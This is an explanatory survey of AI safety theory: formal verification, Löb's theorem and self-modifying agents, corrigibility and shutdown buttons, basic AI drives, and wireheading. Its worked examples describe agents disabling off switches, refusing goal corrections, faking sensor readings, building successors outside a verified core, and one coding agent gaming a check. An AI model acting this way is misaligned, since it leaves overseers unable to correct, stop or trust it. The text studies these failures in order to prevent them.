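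*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the gas tank example, the world model supplies A and the specification supplies G.

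Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers who predict how a real-world system will behave give estimates, not guarantees. He thought it would be reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, but most advocates were promising failure rates of zero. For a machine that synthesises DNA, he found an estimate that it will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. At 1 per cent per order, the machine would probably make a dangerous pathogen within its first 100 orders.

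That objection is strong against Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted to make failure impossible. It is weaker against the 2024 framework, which aims for quantitative guarantees and so allows a small probability of failure. Bounding that probability at one in a billion per order would be well worth doing, if anyone could justify the bound.

A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a harder problem. People can prove that software is secure against attack because they know what it is supposed to do. To prove that it poses no threat to anything else, they would first have to write down every way its actions could harm the rest of the world. An attack on someone else's database may consist entirely of ordinary requests that are each harmless alone, and designers would have to rule out the combination without knowing in advance what it was.

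Defenders of proof reply that the alternatives are worse, and their two reasons hold for the code. First, testers who try to provoke an AI into bad behaviour can find faults but can't show that none remain, and a powerful AI might find the ones they missed. Second, with a proof, people don't have to trust an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt, since anyone can run the checker. But the checker can't examine the world model, so people would still have to trust the experts who wrote it.

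A capable planner also makes rare errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly classifies one plan in 1,000 as safe. A plan picked at random is very unlikely to be one of these mistakes. But a planner that compares 10,000 plans will have about ten of them to choose from, and if skipping a precaution improves a plan's score, those ten may rank highest, even if causing harm is not one of the planner's goals.

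The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can build a good enough world model. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), states the belief that this will eventually be possible. People would be able to audit the models, which would cover the physical and social conditions that people need to flourish. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of that document. In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, and said that its aims continue in full and that no active funding was affected. This reorganisation is not evidence for or against the possibility of such models. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", and nobody has yet built the kind of world model ARIA describes.

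### Guarantees that survive

Despite all these objections, a proof can still guarantee that the controller won't overfill the tank if the sensor is accurate and the chip works. An engineer can use this conditional guarantee even though its conditions may fail, because it lists what to monitor. She can fit a second sensor and close the valve whenever the two disagree. If the tank bursts anyway, she knows the fault is probably not in the verified code. Conditional guarantees about a symbolic AGI would be useful in the same way, and its designers could write many of the assumptions in the language of its knowledge base, where software could check them against incoming data.

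Engineers can also turn a conditional guarantee into a bound on the probability of failure. If G always holds when A does, then

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails).

Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking during a filling, and the tank is in danger only if both stick. If they fail independently, the chance of danger is 1 in 100 million. If ice can block both at once, the chance may be nearly as high as for a single sensor. The bound is only as reliable as the evidence for these numbers, and testing alone provides that evidence slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a standard of less than one failure in a billion uses for highly critical systems. To be 95 per cent confident that a system meets it, testers need about three billion uses in a row without a failure, which takes 95 years at one use a second. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also require a nearly complete understanding of how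 the system works, which they consider infeasible for systems based on machine learning. A readable symbolic system might meet this requirement more easily, though one that had learned most of its own concepts might not.

A bound like this also depends on future conditions resembling those that produced the numbers. It doesn't hold against an attacker or planner that searches for the rare case in which the system fails.

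The strongest guarantees are in narrow domains. A guarantee that a mathematical proof is correct depends on almost nothing physical except the computer that runs the checker. Guarantees about physical outcomes can be nearly as strong when they depend on very little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler "guards" that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They admit this is difficult for a self-driving car, because a guard that prevents collisions has to locate the other vehicles, which usually requires AI. A symbolic AGI would have had the same problem if it relied, as Harnad suggested, on learned detectors to recognise things.

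A spring-loaded vent that opens at 6 bar can protect the gas tank without a sensor or program. If it is large enough and hasn't rusted shut, it will keep the tank from bursting despite the stuck sensor, the faulty memory chip and probably the fire. It works because every way of bursting the tank involves high pressure. The harms that a general intelligence could do have no single physical quantity in common, so nobody knows how to build a comparable safeguard against them.

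## Whether guarantees survive when the system rewrites itself

The proofs about the valve, the kernel and the cruise control all covered programs that stay the same. Yudkowsky expected an AGI to change its own code, perhaps a million times, and his hope depended on its goal surviving every change.

Code that people can read may also be easier for the system to improve. An engineer who sees why the delivery robot keeps turning back can fix rule 2 in a minute, and a program that understood rules could do the same. Changing one of the billions of numbers in a neural network is just as quick, but nobody can tell from the number what difference the change will make. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* called the ability to understand such systems "a double-edged sword" for this reason. If a symbolic AGI made one change a minute and an inspector took ten minutes to review each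 one, the inspector would fall 54 changes further behind every hour.

Before he began Cyc, Lenat built EURISKO, which he described in 1983 and which could edit its own heuristics. It stored them in a readable form that other heuristics could modify, and it scored each one by how valuable it had been. One heuristic earned a high score by claiming credit for discoveries that other heuristics had made, though a person who read it could see the trick.

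### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

One remedy is to allow only changes that the system has proved to be improvements. Many theories of rational agents can't express this idea, because they don't include the agent in the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of AIXI, which exists outside its environment and has to be larger than that environment. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber designed a program that can reason about its own code.

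A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as a program can print its own code.

The searcher goes through possible proofs and candidate rewrites until it proves, for one of the rewrites, that

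u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching),

where u is the expected utility. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's example is a machine in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the greatest possible reward. Its initial problem solver is a general method with a very long set-up phase that earns no reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine would do better to abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

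The alternative to switching now is to search further, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that it isn't worth waiting. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial searcher. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Like any guarantee about the world, it also depends on the environment model, and "better" means better according to whatever utility function the designers supplied.

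The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is useful. Engineers adopt unproved changes all the time after testing them, so Schmidhuber seems wrong to dismiss this concern on the grounds that people can't do much without a proof either. He also showed that some combinations of environment and utility function make it impossible for the machine to prove that any rewrite is useful. Nobody knows how often a realistic machine would be in that position.

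A deeper difficulty arises in another of his examples, where he suggests that the machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile, without calculating exact utilities. A faster searcher is useful because it finds later rewrites sooner. To prove that this is an advantage, the machine seems to need a proof that the rewrites it later proves to be good really will be good.

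### Why a system can't trust all its own proofs

Suppose the controller of a gas plant takes an action only if a theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, proves that the action is safe. The controller is deciding whether to hand the plant to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't predict the successor's individual actions, just as an amateur can't predict Deep Blue's moves, so it has to approve them all at once.

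1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The controller can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. T can't prove the second step, though it seems even more obvious because the controller already relies on T for its own decisions.

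The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be any theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The theory T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

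1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can now prove that T doesn't prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
3. If T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent.
5. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

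If T could prove the controller's second step for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including opening the valve on a full tank. T would then be inconsistent if it could also prove that opening the valve would burst the tank. If T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P, it would be inconsistent even without a proof about the tank, because applying Löb's theorem with "0 = 1" as P shows that T would prove 0 = 1.

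Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, an agent "tiles" if it produces successors like itself, and the problem is how it can trust them to keep similar goals. The agent could avoid the obstacle by separately proving that each of its successor's actions is safe, but then it would have little use for the successor.

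The controller can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose the successor uses T₀ and the controller uses T₁, which is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₁ can prove the second step about T₀, so the controller can hand over the plant. But T₁ can also prove that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't do, so T₀ is strictly weaker than T₁. To build its own successor, the successor has to choose a theory weaker than T₀.

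### Descending theories and how to avoid them

Designers could plan for this by starting with a theory high in the sequence. If T₂ trusts T₁, T₃ trusts T₂ and so on, an agent that begins with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can approve a million successors, one for each of the changes Yudkowsky had in mind, but the sequence still ends. Starting with a theory that trusts all the numbered theories doesn't help, because the agent then has to pick one of them for its successor, and only finitely many theories lie below the one it picks.

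The abilities the successors lose are rather exotic. Running a gas plant will probably never require a proof that T₅₀₀ is consistent, and a weak theory is enough for most engineering. A designer who expects a hundred rewrites can therefore reasonably ignore the problem. The problem matters more for Yudkowsky's hope that an AGI could keep improving itself without losing the ability to check its next change.

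Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed a technique called parametric polymorphism. The agent's theory includes a symbol for an unspecified finite number of remaining levels of trust, and a parent with that number of levels can approve a child with one fewer. Because the agent's proofs must hold whatever the number is, parent and child can run the same code. The code therefore no longer shows the number falling with each generation, but the number doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's surroundings, and the agent still can't prove that everything in its own theory is true.

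Letting agents trust equally strong successors can cause a new problem, which MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. It could press the button now or build a successor to ensure it. If it trusts the successor completely, building one seems good enough. Each successor then reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The descending theories avoid this problem because an agent at the bottom can't pass on the job.

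Löb's theorem constrains agents that use probabilities less, because it applies to what a theory proves. If its successor is sure that an action is safe, a controller might think it 99.9 per cent likely that the action is safe, without having a proof that the successor is right. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, so that its beliefs about itself are almost exactly right. But they proved only that such an assignment exists, and no computer could calculate it.

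Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market. It adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, such a system learns to trust its own later beliefs. It can run on a computer, but it needs far too much computation to be practical, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long the learning takes. Because it is a theory of belief, it also doesn't specify what an agent should do.

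### Agents with no reason to change

Proving that successors can trust one another's beliefs is easier than proving that an agent "tiles", meaning that it would choose to keep its way of making decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but say he didn't show that such agents tile. They sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

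Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its responses to all possible observations by its original beliefs. For one version of the theory, they prove that

E(utility if the agent modifies itself) ≤ E(utility of the best action that doesn't modify it).

Roughly, a self-modification commits the agent to some later response. If the agent expects to choose the best response anyway, the commitment can't improve on what it would have done.

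This is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than a proof about arithmetic, but it is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. The two sides can be equal, so an agent may be indifferent to modifying itself. The theorem also assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, such as the outcome of perfect play in chess. Such an agent would have little need to trust a faster successor's calculations, and that trust was the original difficulty.

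A later online manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove that assumption by using a form of logical induction. The manuscript tracks how the agent's errors about its own future choices affect its estimate of the benefit of a self-modification. These errors add up instead of multiplying, and under certain conditions their average shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. One way to get this result requires a form of independence between the agent's choices in different situations, and another makes the agent explore its environment.

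An average error that shrinks to zero may not be enough for safety. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers to modify itself at its 10th decision, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on. After a million decisions it has made only six mistakes, and its average error is still falling. But if one of those mistakes removes its goal, the original agent may have no later chance to learn from it. Exploration raises a similar worry, because trying out a rewrite may be irreversible.

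These theorems are about idealised agents, and they make goal preservation look more achievable than it did in 2013. Nobody has used them to prove anything about an AGI, because nobody has a design for an AGI that they would apply to.

### A goal preserved by mistake

A proof that an agent will keep its goal would be just as valid if the goal were wrong. The pump controller described earlier had a goal connected to the moisture sensor's reading instead of the cellar. It plans to put a bag over the sensor, which gives it an expected utility of 1.00. If an engineer corrects its goal, it will run the pump instead, and the sensor will read "dry" with a probability of only 0.99, so it does better under its present goal by refusing the correction. Stronger protection against changes to the goal would make the mistake harder for the engineer to fix.

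One response is to make the willingness to accept corrections part of what the agent preserves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. Each action has two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. Both get the score the agent would expect after rejecting the update, and the accepting version also gets a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.01, the pump controller gets 1.00 for refusing the engineer's correction and 1.01 for accepting it, so it accepts.

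The paper extends this to successors by penalising the agent for creating any agent that doesn't both accept updates and pass this property on. It proves that the construction works for a broad class of goals. But the proof relies on identifying which actions create a new agent, and the paper leaves fully defining them to future work. Training a neural network on a goal that resists correction clearly counts, and persuading a stranger to train one might too.

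Accepting corrections also does little good if the system can no longer learn from them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a system which expands the range of ideas it can represent may reach a point where a limited number of corrections no longer generalises to new cases. In the pump example, the caretaker's four mornings were enough to single out one of 81 possible rules. But suppose the learner rewrites itself to consider 20 observations instead of four. If the two mornings when the pump should have run happen to agree on eight of the new observations, at least 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the same records. One might be that the pump should run only if the float is up, the mains is on and the garage door is closed.

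### Testing changes instead of proving them

People have now built programs that rewrite themselves without requiring proofs first. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes AI coding agents that edit their own code. The system tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them, any of which can become the parent of later ones. The agents improved considerably on programming benchmarks, although the developers reported a case in which one gamed a check on its behaviour.

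The agents changed the program around a language model, not the model's weights. This is only weak evidence that readable code is easier for systems to improve, because retraining a large network also costs far more than editing a program.

Testing lets a system adopt useful changes that nobody could prove are useful, but it is less good at showing what will happen several changes later. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's performance on programming benchmarks and its potential for further self-improvement. A high-scoring agent might therefore be a poor starting point for later versions.

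*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. If a system may update itself in any way, no measurement of its first update can guarantee that it will be able to improve later. In the proof, the original agent answers four tasks with 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the first update changes these answers to 1, 0, 0 and 1. In one version of the system, a further update can change them to 1, 1, 0 and 1, while in the other, no later update improves anything. Both versions have the same language model, starting agent, tests and first successor, so nobody could have told them apart at that stage.

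That theorem is about lost opportunities, but repeated changes can also do harm. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when a system selects changes by an imperfect measure of its real objective, its performance on that objective can fall, even if it never modifies its goals. EURISKO's scores were such a measure.

Testing would also be a slow way to reach the reliability that Yudkowsky wanted. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one change in a million is catastrophic, testers would need to see about three million changes without a catastrophe. Those changes would have to be typical of future ones, and the method of choosing changes would have to stay the same. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised method might relax the standard for accepting changes or consider changes that the old method excluded,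 and concludes that any guarantees about the old method then need checking again.

### A core that the system may not change

Designers could avoid much of this by forbidding the system to alter a small, verified core. The core might contain the goal, the inference engine and a program that decides which changes to accept. Everything the system learned would be data for the core to use. The proof about the core would hold however many rules the system added, as the soundness proof for a simple inference engine does.

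This also avoids the Löbian obstacle. People would have to prove the core correct only once, in whatever theory they chose. The core would never need to prove that a new version of itself was trustworthy, because there would be no new versions.

seL4 already works in roughly this way. Its proof that one program can't change another's data without permission doesn't depend on what the programs do, so it covers a program that rewrites itself every second. Designers could protect the gas plant similarly, with a fixed check that keeps the valve closed whenever the pressure reading is too high. The system could then rewrite all its other rules without affecting that guarantee. For restrictions on a few known actions, this seems a good answer to the problem of self-modification, and it rests on a system that people have built.

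A goal is harder to protect in this way. Suppose the core has to decide whether a proposed change would make the system better at pursuing its goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that such checks run into limits like those on the halting problem. For example, a change could run the checker on the change's own code, then make the system worse if the checker approves it and better if the checker rejects it. A checker that always gives an answer will be wrong about this change.

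The checker can avoid the mistake by rejecting anything it can't settle, as a Gödel machine does, but it will then reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* identifies another option, limiting both the evaluation and the set of proposals. For example, the core might choose among 100 candidate changes by running each on 1,000 cases for at most a minute. This test would always give an answer, but only about those 1,000 cases.

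Fixing the core may also leave most of the system's behaviour open to change. In the logic program that Devienne and colleagues constructed, one fixed rule and one fixed fact can carry out any computation, depending on the goal they receive. If a symbolic AGI's records could contain programs, and its core ran them, the system could change how it planned and what it worked towards without modifying the core. Designers could forbid programs in the records, but that would limit what the system could learn.

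Developers may also want to make the core editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter the process that maintained its archive and chose which agents would become parents, but its developers suggested that future versions might. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, with performance gains in several domains. A company with a verified core would be tempted to make it editable too if a competitor's system improved faster without one.

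An AGI that couldn't alter its core might still write a new program without that core and run it on another computer. The proof about the original core would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the new program. To prevent this, the core would have to detect when the system was building a successor, even if it did so in small pieces or through people who didn't know what they were building. The seL4 kernel can stop a program from writing to a protected part of memory because the hardware detects every attempt. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether an email is part of an attempt to build another AGI.

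## What an explicit utility function makes safer and what it makes more dangerous

Preserving a goal through a million changes is useful only if it was the right goal. The modular agent's goal is a utility function, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

Consider a controller for a mountain reservoir. It can send water through a tunnel to turbines in the next valley or release it into the river below the dam, where it generates nothing. Its goal is a single line:

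U = units of electricity generated today.

An auditor can read that line quickly. The power company and the farmers downstream can argue about it before anyone switches the controller on, an engineer can edit it, and a mathematician can use it in a proof. None of this is as easy with a neural network, because people have to infer its aims from its behaviour or internal patterns. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that if a system also records where each goal came from and who may change it, software can detect conflicts between goals and unauthorised edits. It concedes that such records can't determine which values the system should adopt.

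### What the reservoir's goal leaves out

Suppose the controller is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Electricity | River below the dam | Utility | Utility with a penalty of 50 for a dry river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the water | 100 | enough for the farms | 100 | 100 |
| Divert all of it | 101 | dry | 101 | 51 |

A maximiser whose goal values electricity but gives a river no weight will divert all the river's water for even a thousandth of a unit more electricity. A specification for ordinary software can also leave out something that matters, but the software may never happen to cause the harm. A maximiser compares plans, so it will tend to find the harmful one whenever that plan scores even slightly higher.

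The line contains no mistake for an auditor to find. To notice the problem, the auditor has to know that dams affect rivers and wonder why the goal doesn't include the river. People have enough experience of dams to ask that question. With a general intelligence, they would have to think of everything the system might affect.

Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it in a minute by adding a penalty of 50 for a dry river, which makes the controller share the water. But the penalty covers only what its designer thought of. If the penalty depends on the day's total flow, the controller could avoid it by releasing all the water in ten minutes and flooding the farms.

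### Why a maximiser protects its off switch

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that people will switch the controller off before it generates anything. If it runs, it will generate 100 units. It could disable the switch, but this would reduce its output by 1 unit.

EU(leave the switch alone) = 0.9 × 100 = 90

EU(disable the switch) = 100 − 1 = 99

So the controller disables the switch, and it would do so as long as it lost fewer than 10 units by doing it. Nothing in its goal refers to switches or survival. The motive follows from the goal together with the controller's beliefs about what people will do, so someone who read only the goal could easily miss it.

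*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being switched off, and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. They would do so because all of these help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gave the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It argued that if being turned off means playing no chess, the machine should try to prevent it.

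This danger exists whether or not the goal is written down. Omohundro said in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that his argument applied equally to neural networks, theorem provers and every other design. He expected a system whose goal was implicit in its code to make that goal explicit, so that its later versions would keep pursuing it.

Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become more like utility maximisers over time, because they would remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A theorem in economics shows that an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

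*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, claims the argument rests on the idea that, for a goal-seeking system, the goal always justifies the means. That accurately describes the reservoir controller, which has nothing except its goal to weigh against the means, but it isn't true of every program with a goal. Deep Blue had an explicit goal and never resisted being switched off, because it considered only chess moves. The arithmetic applies to an agent that can think of tampering with the switch, predict the result, and compare it with the alternative.

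### A goal that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. The paper studies the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button and lists five requirements for the agent's utility function.

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
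2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of penalizing the agent for tampering with the button. The agent would still benefit from staying on, so the penalty would only give it a reason to look for a method that the definition of tampering didn't cover. The reservoir controller, for example, might leave the switch alone and persuade its operator to take the day off. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

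Another approach is to give the agent some utility for being switched off. In the reservoir example, suppose the controller can also guarantee that it is switched off by provoking people into doing it, and that this loses it 1 unit too.

| Utility of being switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Provoke people into using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | **99** | −1 |
| 200 | 110 | 99 | **199** |
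| 100 | **100** | 99 | 99 |

If the reward for being switched off is too low, the controller disables the switch. If it is too high, the controller tries to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm people. A reward of 100 works only while running is also worth 100. If heavy rain raises the value of running to 150, leaving the switch alone is worth 145 and disabling it is worth 149, so the controller disables it.

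The reward therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Such an AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, so he explored how to make it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this idea with two utility functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutdown:

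U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and

U = U_S + f if somebody does, where

f = E(U_N | not pressed) − E(U_S | pressed).

The correction f depends on what the agent does before anyone can press the button, and makes the agent expect exactly the same utility whether or not someone presses it. This agent provably shuts down when someone presses the button and, until then, acts exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press it.

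That last property causes two failures. Suppose the controller is writing software for some new pumps, and making them obey the shutdown button would use an extra 0.01 units of electricity. If they don't obey it, U_S assigns a shutdown a utility of minus one million, because the pumps would keep running. But f rises by a million to compensate, so the controller saves 0.01 units by letting the pumps ignore the button. The researchers proved that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the saving or how bad the result.

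In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. When it plans, the agent considers only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, and builds it. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would shut it down.

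Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might prevent the coin problem. They considered the pump problem harder because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to the method. None of the proposals they examined met all five requirements. They also assumed that someone could write U_S, but called this assumption unrealistic because it is hard to define a safe shutdown for a very intelligent agent. The corrigibility transformation from the previous section handles successors better, if someone can define what counts as creating one.

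These results also show an advantage of explicit goals. The researchers used algebra to discover that the agent would build the arm, years before anyone could have built such an agent. They could do this only because the agent's goal was a formula.

### When the world model outgrows the goal

A written goal depends on an ontology, the kinds of things a system uses to describe the world. If the system learns that the world isn't made of those things, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

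He tested a possible solution on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best translation it found matched the positions as follows.

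| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right-hand end corresponds to the old one, so the agent still goes there, as its designers would have wanted. If the goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end, position 4 would have had a utility of 1 and position 3 about 0.5. No person made that judgement about value, though it seems reasonable.

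De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The corridor was also an easy case, because the new model still had two ends. Suppose the reservoir's goal requires "enough water in the river", and the controller learns that the river and the groundwater are parts of a single system. If it lets the river bed dry out while plenty of water flows underground, a farmer with a well and an angler would probably disagree about whether it has met the requirement. The person who wrote the goal may never have considered the question.

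Hand-written rules have this problem too, but a maximiser makes it worse because it may score higher under whichever interpretation lets it generate more electricity. An explicit goal at least lets designers see which terms need a new definition. They could have the system stop and ask whenever one of those terms no longer fits its model, provided it can recognise the mismatch.

### Goals about the world and goals about the input

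One way to keep a goal usable when the system's ontology changes is to define it in terms of the system's input, because the sensor still sends numbers however much the model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises the reward signal it receives. But an agent with such a goal has a reason to take control of the signal, as the pump controller did when it put a bag over its moisture sensor.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined how general this problem is. They considered four idealised agents based on AIXI, each with access to a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to change its observations before it receives them.

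| Agent | What it seeks | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the greatest reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations that teach it about its environment | No, because its own inventions teach it little |

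The goal-seeking agent's use of the box is the most surprising, because this agent gains nothing more once it has reached its goal. But the value of reaching the goal halves with every step. Suppose reaching it without the box takes ten steps, while the box can produce the right observation in one. Ring and Orseau's argument implies that the agent will use the box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 512 chance that the box exists. They also noted that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent this, because faking the observation does maximise the agent's utility function.

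They then let the environment change the agents' code. In a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only purpose was to keep its code intact. Because its reward was fixed at the maximum, the reinforcement-learning agent could gain only more time. They presented most of these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs, and the agents are too powerful for any computer to run.

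The usual answer is to define the goal in terms of the world. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can simply increase it, but if its goal is to win games, changing the number achieves nothing. Bill Hibbard similarly proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the model then has to be accurate, but argues that a bad model causes simpler failures anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

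Designers of an explicit goal therefore have to choose between defining it in terms of the agent's input and defining it in terms of the world. A goal about the input keeps its meaning when the model changes, but the agent can fake success. Defining the goal in terms of the world makes success harder to fake, but the goal then depends on the model, including the parts the agent learned for itself.

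### One wrong sign

A short goal is easy to correct and equally easy to ruin. With the penalty for a dry river, the reservoir's goal is

U = electricity − 50 × (1 if the river is dry, otherwise 0).

If someone types a plus instead of the minus, sharing the water is still worth 100, but diverting all of it is now worth 151. Omohundro described an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. The rest of the system is unaffected, so the agent pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls the utility function a system's most precious part for this reason. The altered agent might also resist correction, as the pump controller did.

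This danger seems the easiest to prevent, as long as people check the goal before the agent starts pursuing it. They can keep a list of plans whose correct ranking they know and have software test every new version of the goal against it. A goal with the wrong sign would fail on the first pair of plans in which only one dried up the river. The test works because the goal is a separate function that people can evaluate without running the agent, but it can't reveal an omission that nobody thought to test for.

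### Whether anyone could have written human values down

A goal for a general intelligence would have to cover far more than rivers. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump that makes a chosen outcome more likely. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner specifies an increase in her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother might fall from a window and break her neck.

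Adding an exception still leaves others out. The owner also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else, and can't know in advance which of these will matter. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought the shortest complete description of a person's values would be finite but long.

If he was right, a safe written goal for a general intelligence would lose much of its appeal. People can read the reservoir's goal at a glance because it leaves nearly everything out. Auditing a million lines about health, dogs and consent would be more like auditing Cyc. MIRI's researchers did not plan to write such a list. In a passage of their research agenda that Matthew Barnett later quoted, they compared human intentions to the appearance of cats, which nobody can define in a hand-written rule but a program can learn from examples.

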